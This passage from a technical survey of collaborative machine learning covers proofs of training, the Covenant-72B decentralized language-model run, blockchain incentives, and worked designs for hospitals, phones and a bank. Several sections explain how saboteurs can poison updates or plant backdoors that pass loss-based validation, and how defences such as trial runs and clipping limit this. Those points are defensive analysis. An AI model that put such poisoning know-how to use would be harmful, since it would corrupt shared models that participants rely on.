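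Even inside trusted hardware, a program that computes a median has to add more noise than one that computes an average, because one patient can shift the median up to ten times as far when there are ten hospitals. This makes it hard to combine strong privacy, resistance to cheating and accuracy. The tradeoff matters less with thousands of participants because the noise averages out.

None of these rules guarantees that the loss of accuracy stays within the limit of two percentage points, so the hospitals have to do a trial run first. They can train on public images while one hospital acts as the attacker, and measure how much accuracy the others lose. During real training, each hospital already tests the classifiers it receives, and it should reject any round that sharply lowers accuracy. This check catches crude sabotage but not a backdoor, and it does not identify the attacker.

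### Proving that the work was done

A network that pays strangers for training needs a way to check that they did the work. The simplest check is to repeat it. In *Verde* (2025), two or more providers run the same training program. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step at which they disagree by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, which takes about 15 comparisons in a run of 20,000 steps. The referee then finds the disputed operation within that step and recomputes only that. This gives the correct result as long as one provider is honest. Because different chips can round the same calculation differently, Verde includes operations that give identical results on all of them. The total overhead is at least twofold and less than tenfold.

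Recomputation needs the training data, so outsiders cannot use it to check training on a hospital's private images. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem. The trainer writes the computation as a long list of equations, commits to all the intermediate numbers, and proves that they satisfy the equations without revealing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects proving times, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds figures for Kaizen and its own system. The systems use different hardware and settings, so only large differences in proving time are meaningful.

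| What the proof covers | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| One full training step (Kaizen) | VGG-11, an image classifier | about 15 minutes |
| One training step for an adapter (VeriLoRA) | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Clipping and noise, per training example (VeriDP) | up to 11.2 million parameters | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds |
| A finished model's loss on 512 tokens (zkLLMPoT) | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
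| The same | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |
| One generated token (Attestable) | 31 billion parameters | 0.02 seconds |

At 15 minutes a step, proving one hospital's 20,000 training steps would take 208 days. Proving an adapter step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. VeriDP can handle models of the hospitals' size and proves what the hospitals need to know about noise. If each proof takes 8.5 seconds per image, proving 100 passes over 10,000 images would take 98 days on one processor core. A hospital could spread the work over many cores, but Xia and colleagues name memory as the main limit.

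Checking a proof is easy by comparison. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the final proof for a whole fine-tuning run is 4.1 MB, and a laptop verifies it in 0.18 seconds.

The fastest systems prove less. Liang and colleagues, for example, certify what a finished model can do but not how it was trained. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor chooses test texts, so the trainer cannot tune the model to the test. The trainer then proves the model's loss on those texts. The proving time does not depend on the length of training, but it counts only the model's main operations. With ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI* (2026), the trainer also commits to the training data, so auditors can later ask for other calculations on the data and the model.

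No proof of training shows that the records were true. A hospital that stamps patches on its images and labels them falsely can train on them exactly as agreed and produce a valid proof. Attestation by trusted hardware is far faster, but it doesn't show that the records were true either.

### Covenant-72B: training with strangers

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the largest open test so far, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Earlier projects of this kind admitted only approved participants, but anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors could join this one. At least 70 different participants contributed over the run, training the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly public web text.

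In each round, a participant trains alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes, and uploads the change in its model. It sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which makes the upload 146 times smaller. A program called a validator then decides which uploads count:

1. It measures the loss on a small batch of text before and after applying a participant's update. A useful update lowers the loss.
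2. It repeats this on text that it assigned to the participant and on other text. An update that helps more on the other text gets a negative score, because the participant probably copied it or skipped the assigned work.
3. It combines these scores with quick checks, such as whether the participant is up to date, and keeps a ranking over time.
4. It selects at most 20 updates and scales them by their median length, so that no single one dominates the average.

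On average, 24.4 participants were active in a round and the validator accepted 16.9.

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, so the processors were computing 94.5% of the time. This is inconsistent with the link speeds they give, which are 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, uploading a compressed update of about 2 GB would take 143 seconds, and downloading 17 of them would take about nine minutes. The figures would be consistent if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast.

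| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | strangers, over the internet | one data centre | one data centre |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
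| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

The model is roughly level with K2 and somewhat behind LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. That is remarkable for a model trained by strangers, though LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. The mix of training text also differs between the models, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training method. A chat version beat both rivals' chat models on following instructions and on one mathematics test, but scored 63.9% on school maths against K2's 79.0%. The team did the chat training itself, offline, so those scores are little evidence of how well training by strangers works.

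Covenant-72B does not protect participants' data, because they upload their updates without masks or privacy noise to storage that all the others can read. Its scoring would not work for hospitals that must keep their records private, because the validator needs samples of the text on which each participant trained. A backdoor could also pass the scoring, since an update that lowers the loss on ordinary text may also add a hidden response to a rare phrase. Participants also have to trust the validator, which decides what enters the model.

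### What a blockchain adds

Covenant-72B uses Bittensor, a blockchain network, to coordinate and reward participants. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single operator can secretly rewrite it. It can record who committed to what and when, hold deposits, and pay rewards automatically.

The fixed order of entries helps prevent copying. In a commit-and-reveal scheme, participants first publish a fingerprint of their work and later the work itself, so a copycat sees it too late to claim it first. Lui and colleagues simulated copycats who take other people's proposals for training tasks and resubmit them with a higher fee. Without protection, the copycats succeeded on 4.4% of tasks. Commit-and-reveal cut this to zero but raised the waiting time from 1.1 to 4.6 seconds. Requiring a deposit cut it to 1.3% with no extra delay. When a community vote checked each proposal,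 copycats got in first on 8.3% of tasks but collected the reward for only 0.2%, and the wait rose to 17 seconds.

They also tested four ways to detect a stolen adapter of about 10 MB, and all four caught every theft.

| Method | Time to protect | Loss on test data (1.710 without protection) |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 15 minutes | 1.924 |
| Proof of learning (a log of the training) | 75 minutes | 1.697 |
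| Commit-and-reveal | 104 minutes | 1.710 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 0.18 seconds | 1.710 |

The proof in the last row covers properties of the small adapter, not its training, which takes other systems minutes per step to prove. The same paper also tests defences against copying a finished model through queries, but that experiment is uninformative because the copying barely worked even without a defence. The undefended copy reached only 15% accuracy, compared with 85% for the original and 10% for guessing.

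Deposits discourage cheating only if somebody detects it. If skipping the training saves €1,000 and the deposit is €5,000, cheating pays unless the risk of being caught exceeds 20%. Duan and colleagues design a system around deposits. A trainer deposits more than the model is worth before receiving it, and the owner deposits too, in case the model is fake. Trainers publish a fingerprint of the finished model before the test data appear, and outsiders verify the model's score. Duan and colleagues have tested the design only in numerical simulations. It also assumes that participants want the reward, so it does not address saboteurs who are willing to lose the deposit.

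Lui and colleagues caution that a permanent record cannot stop poisoned updates. The ledger also doesn't protect the software around it. In July 2024, an attacker uploaded a false version of Bittensor's software to a public package library and stole users' keys. The team halted all transactions on the network in response, which showed how much control the team still had. Lui and colleagues also report concerns that the network's largest validators could collude over rewards.

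For ten hospitals that know one another, a contract already sets who takes part and what the penalties are. A signed log, with a copy at every hospital, would give them the same record of commitments without tokens or publishing anything.

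## Choosing a class: the order of questions and three worked cases

A contract can settle who takes part and who is liable for cheating, but the parties still have to decide what to share. Seven questions narrow the choice. They begin with facts about the data and the parties, which can rule out whole classes, and end with threats, which mostly determine what protection to add.

| Question | Answer | What it rules out |
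|---|---|---|
| Do the parties hold different people, or different facts about the same people? | Different facts | Averaging models; distillation and votes, unless the public records contain both sets of facts |
| How many parties are there? | Two | Hiding a message in a sum, because the other party can subtract its own |
| | About ten | Hiding whether a participant took part |
| | Thousands | Designs that need every party online at the same time |
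| Is there a usable public set? | No | Distillation and votes, unless participants generate inputs safely |
| Do the parties use the same architecture? | No | Averaging parameters or updates |
| Is the exchange once or continuing? | Once | Split learning and repeated averaging |
| Who sees the output? | Outsiders get the model's file | Models trained on private data without noise |
| | Outsiders only send queries | Unlimited answers, if each one uses up privacy budget |
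| May participants cheat? | Yes | Plain averages with no limit on each contribution |

Before answering "no" to the architecture question, the parties should check whether they need different networks. They may use them only out of habit, and agreeing on a common one keeps model-sharing available.

These questions do not settle who runs the exchange. Jin, Kannengießer and colleagues, in *A Design Toolbox for the Development of Collaborative Distributed Machine Learning Systems*, split the work into five roles, such as selecting participants, training and combining results. They find four common ways to assign the roles, which they call archetypes:

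- Confidentiality: nobody holds the whole model, as in split learning. Traffic is high, and the parties must stay together for later predictions.
- Control: one party leads, as in ordinary federated learning. If it crashes, training stops.
- Flexibility: members come and go, as in gossip. This makes cheats hard to trace or punish.
- Robustness: many members can fill every role, so training survives drop-outs, but each member needs a powerful computer.

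"Robustness" here covers crashes but not sabotage. The last three archetypes all exchange parameters or gradients, so the toolbox is most useful after the parties have chosen a class.

### Comparisons on the same task

All 51 distillation studies reviewed in *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* report better accuracy than parameter averaging. That is hard to accept without reservation, because each study came from a team promoting its own method, and other teams have found the opposite.

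Yan, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained adapters for GPT-2 on questions from bank customers. Three participants held 1,667 questions each, and another 5,002 served as the public set. After 100 rounds, exchanging adapters gave the highest accuracy, exchanging activations caused the most traffic, and exchanging logits (distillation) took the most computing. Distillation was less accurate than exchanging adapters even though its public questions came from the same collection as the private ones.

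The number of exchanges also affects accuracy and traffic. *Revisiting Ensembling in One-Shot Federated Learning* (Allouah, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among 20 participants. Averaging parameters after a single exchange gave 10% to 17% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Co-Boosting, a leading method with one exchange, fell 14 to 27 points short of FedAdam, which averages over many rounds. The paper's own method, FENS, came within about three points of FedAdam. In FENS, participants upload their trained classifiers once, receive everybody else's, and then jointly train a small network that merges the 20 predictions into one. FENS sent about four times as much data as Co-Boosting, and FedAdam sent at least 10.9 times as much as FENS.

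The most direct test of outputs against parameters dates from May 2026. Lanier, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning*, simulated 50 participants with about 1,000 images each and no coordinator. In their method, LNTrust, each participant does the following:

1. It trains alone.
2. It sends some held-out images to its neighbours, who return class probabilities, and checks the answers against its own labels.
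3. It trains a small network that gives each neighbour a trust weight, based on six measures such as accuracy on the classes it needs.
4. It continues training on its own labels and on the neighbours' weighted predictions for unlabelled images. If the neighbours do worse than its own model, it gives their predictions less influence.
5. After training, it asks the neighbours about every new image and combines the answers using the trust weights.

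The experiments on CIFAR-10 used two settings. In one, 90% of the participants ran a small network and the best-connected 10% ran a larger one, with about four neighbours each. In the other, everyone ran the small network and had about 25 neighbours.

| Method | What participants exchange | Mixed networks | One network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | Nothing | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| D-PSGD | Parameters | Cannot run | 87.0% |
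| Gossip averaging | Parameters | Cannot run | 84.2% |
| Mutual distillation (DML) | Predictions | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| LNTrust | Predictions | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| LNTrust, without asking neighbours after training | Predictions | 82.9% | 80.3% |

When all participants use the same network, D-PSGD, in which neighbours mix their parameters during training, beats LNTrust by 2.6 points. When their networks differ, the ranking reverses, and LNTrust beats the best rival that exchanges predictions by seven points.

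But the comparison left out parameter exchange, which could not work across the mixed networks. Nine in ten participants ran the same network and could have averaged their parameters, or all 50 could have adopted that network, but Lanier and colleagues tested neither option. Much of LNTrust's gain also comes from consulting neighbours after training, which raised accuracy to 84.3% with mixed networks even without distillation. A hospital doing this would have to send every new patient's image to other hospitals, which amounts to sharing data.

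The reported savings in traffic are doubtful too. All participants used frozen pretrained networks and trained only the last part, but the traffic figure for parameter exchange includes the full weights. If the trained part is a single layer with ten classes, it has about 12,800 parameters, or 51 kB. The predictions for 1,000 images take 40 kB, which is nearly as much. Lanier and colleagues give no formal privacy guarantee and did not test what happens when neighbours cheat.

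On satellite photos, LNTrust reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the next best method. Consulting neighbours after training did not improve accuracy on these photos. LNTrust is therefore a good candidate when devices cannot all run the same network and their images are not secret.

### Ten hospitals

The hospitals hold different patients, have a public dataset and can agree on one architecture. They need ε ≤ 2 per patient against a malicious coordinator with two helpers, because outside clinics will receive the classifier file. The table combines the traffic and noise figures found so far. The clipping limit C is the maximum norm of an average gradient or a list of activations.

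| Design | Traffic per hospital, both directions | Noise for ε = 2 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images to the coordinator | 1.04 GB | Too late to protect the images | The coordinator reads everything |
| Images to trusted hardware | 1.04 GB | As little as a trusted curator adds | Trust in the chip and its location |
| Full model, 100 rounds | 8.8 GB | 0.9·C | Slow training |
| Adapters, 100 rounds | 0.3 GB | 0.16·C | The pretrained network must suit the task |
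| Logits, 100 rounds | 0.54 GB | 9·C, or 1.6·C with adapters | Each hospital needs its own noise |
| Activations from an early layer, 100 passes | 1.6 TB | Even more than for the last layer | Traffic |
| Activations from the last layer, 100 passes | 4.1 GB | 120·C for a single pass | No other patient hides the message |
| Votes on 1,000 images | 0.5 GB | 122 on each count of 1,000 votes | Rare diagnoses lose |
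| Finished classifier, once | 0.09 GB | 9·C | Weak classifiers, hard to merge |

The hospitals should share adapters for a network pretrained on public images. In each round, every hospital sums its clipped gradients, adds its share of the noise, and sends one masked total. Allowing for five hospitals that collude or drop out raises the noise from 0.16·C to 0.23·C.

Adapters also limit cheating, because they shrink each hospital's share of the noise from 40,000·C to about 7,000·C, while its clipped gradients can add up to 10,000·C. A length limit that accepts honest messages would then let a dishonest hospital send an update only about 1.2 times as long as the longest honest one, compared with four times without adapters. Most honest updates are much shorter than the longest possible one, so the hospitals still need the trial run with an attacker to check their two-point limit.

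Noisy voting is the second choice because the rarest disease could hardly ever win a vote. It needs no common architecture, and one cheating hospital can change at most a tenth of the votes. Trusted hardware would probably be more accurate than either method, provided the hospitals trust the chip maker and keep the machine away from the coordinator.

Whether the adapters will reach the required 85% is uncertain, because the benefit of joint training varies widely between medical projects. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), 24 of 25 centres got better results on blood counts from federated training than from training alone. In *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular Canal* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, the average AUC was 0.672 for training alone,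 0.757 for federated training and 0.831 for pooling, so federated training recovered 53% of the gap between training alone and pooling. The hospitals need to recover 50% with noise included, so a similar result would leave them almost no margin.

The gap may be small. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, trained models on 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems. Pooling raised the average AUC only from 0.810 to 0.816, and models trained at one site became competitive after about 3,000 examples, fewer than the 10,000 each hospital has here.

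The way models are evaluated can also distort the gap between federated and pooled training. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026) criticises an earlier comparison for using the pooled model from its best point in training but the federated models from their last round. In the paper's own controlled test of predicting deaths in hospital, federated training matched pooled training.

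### Ten thousand phones

Suppose 10,000 phones each hold 5,000 typed words, about 30 kB, and a keyboard company wants to improve a next-word model with five million parameters. A secret may appear in many messages, so the privacy guarantee must cover all of a phone's data together. It must hold against both the company's server and other users. Some phones may also be fake.

Model-sharing is the best choice here too. The phones train adapters with about 156,000 parameters, starting from a model pretrained on public text, and mask their updates in random groups. With only 10,000 phones and ε = 2 over 100 rounds, the noise in the average has length 1.1·C, while the average update has length at most C. With 100,000 phones, the noise would fall to 0.11·C. If the company can't recruit that many, it could accept an ε of about 8, which is within the range Google reports for its keyboard. That would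 lower the noise to 0.28·C. Each phone would send and receive about 125 MB, over 4,000 times the size of its text, but could do so overnight on Wi-Fi.

Sharing logits is impractical for this task because a language model scores every word in its vocabulary for each word it predicts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the example Yan and colleagues give, the scores for 1,000 predicted words take 200 MB per round.

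Noisy voting is again the second choice, and with 10,000 voters it can protect all of a phone's data. For ε = 2, the phones could vote on 1,000 next words with noise of 122 on each count, but 1,000 words is very little training text. Across a vocabulary of 50,000, the largest noise value would typically be about 500, so a word chosen by fewer than 5% of the phones would usually lose. New slang and names, which the company most wants to learn, would rarely get that many votes.

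Fake phones remain a weakness of the chosen design. At ε of about 8, each phone's share of the noise is about 40 times as long as the longest permitted update. A fake phone could therefore replace its noise with a false update of the same length. If the company fears sabotage more than an attack on its servers, it should add up the updates in trusted hardware, where the program can clip each one itself.

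### A bank and a shop

A bank has financial data on 50,000 customers and knows which 1% of them failed to repay a loan. A shop knows what the same people buy. The bank wants to predict who will repay, but neither party may see the other's data, and the shop must not learn who defaulted. They can't average their models because they hold different kinds of data about the same people. A masked sum wouldn't protect them either, because with only two parties, each could subtract its own value from the total to find the other's.

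The two should train a small model, such as logistic regression, on secret-shared data. They first match their common customers cryptographically, then each runs one of the two servers that hold the pieces. With 40 facts per customer, one pass over the data takes about four million multiplications. In a common protocol, each server sends two masked eight-byte numbers per multiplication, or 64 MB per pass and 1.3 GB for 20 passes, not counting the traffic for preparing the random numbers. Either party could still corrupt the result by sending false messages, so they also need checks against these.

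The score in logistic regression is the bank's part plus the shop's part, so a bank that knew its own weights and the exact score could subtract its part and learn something about each customer's shopping. The parties should therefore keep the weights in pieces and reveal only a decision, such as "approve" or "ask for more documents". Each decision still reveals a little, so a formal privacy guarantee would need noise and a limit on queries.

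Split learning is the second-best choice. It can train a larger network with far less computing, but its messages concern individual customers. The returned gradients can show the shop who defaulted, and the shop's activations can reveal purchases to the bank. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025) compares the defences and rates encryption and secure computation high on privacy but resource-intensive or slow, and noise only medium on privacy. It lists none of these as protecting against a malicious party.

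Jin and colleagues suggest assisted learning for financial firms that want to hide their models. The parties exchange their models' errors instead of parameters. Exchanging errors would reveal the bank's labels. If its first model gives everyone a 1% risk, the error is 0.99 for each defaulter and −0.01 for everyone else.

### Combining classes and adding up the privacy cost

The hospitals could combine votes and shared models. Their teacher models vote on public images, a student model learns from the noisy labels, and the hospitals then improve the student with noisy adapter updates. Training the student on the labels adds no privacy loss beyond that of the votes. The adapter updates use the same patients' data again, so their privacy loss adds to that of the votes.

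The hospitals should add the costs in ρ, the quantity used earlier for noisy updates and votes, and convert to ε once at the end:

ρ = Q/σ² + T/(2z²).

The first term covers Q votes with noise σ, and the second covers T rounds with noise z·C. The limit of ε = 2 corresponds to ρ of about 0.068. If the votes and the rounds each get half of this ρ, the teachers can label only 500 images instead of 1,000, and z rises from 27 to 38. Converting each half to ε separately and adding the results gives 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8, which overstates the privacy loss.

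The privacy losses of separate steps do not add up if each patient's record enters only one step. For example, FENS trains the classifiers on 90% of each participant's data and the merging network on the other 10%. If both steps added noise, a patient's ε would be that of the step that used their record. One step without noise, such as sending raw activations, leaves the whole design without a finite ε, even if the other steps add noise. Trial runs on private images also count toward ε if their results influence what the hospitals release.

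Published figures are a poor guide to these totals. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* reviewed 51 distillation studies and found only four with formal differential privacy. Those four used ε values from 0.5 to 10 and did not consistently report δ or how privacy losses add up.

### Signs of a wrong choice

- Accuracy is no better than training alone. Mutual distillation scored 79.5% against 79.1% in the mixed-network test by Lanier and colleagues, which is within the variation between runs. A pooled baseline on similar public data shows whether the method failed or there was little to gain, as for the three US health systems.
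- Traffic exceeds that of pooling. This is acceptable if the records must not leave, as with the phones. If a recipient could lawfully and safely hold them, the parties should pool the data.
- The average rises but one participant does worse than alone. That participant needs a model partly its own, for example with a last layer that it does not share.
- Accuracy levels off long before the last round. Burkhart and colleagues obtained most of their gains within five to ten rounds. If ten rounds were enough for the hospitals, traffic would fall to a tenth and z from 27 to about 9.
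- The noise is several times longer than the signal. The unit of protection may be too large, or the class may hide each person among too few others.
- The parties want to part after training, but every prediction still needs all of them. They should have chosen a class that leaves each with a complete model.
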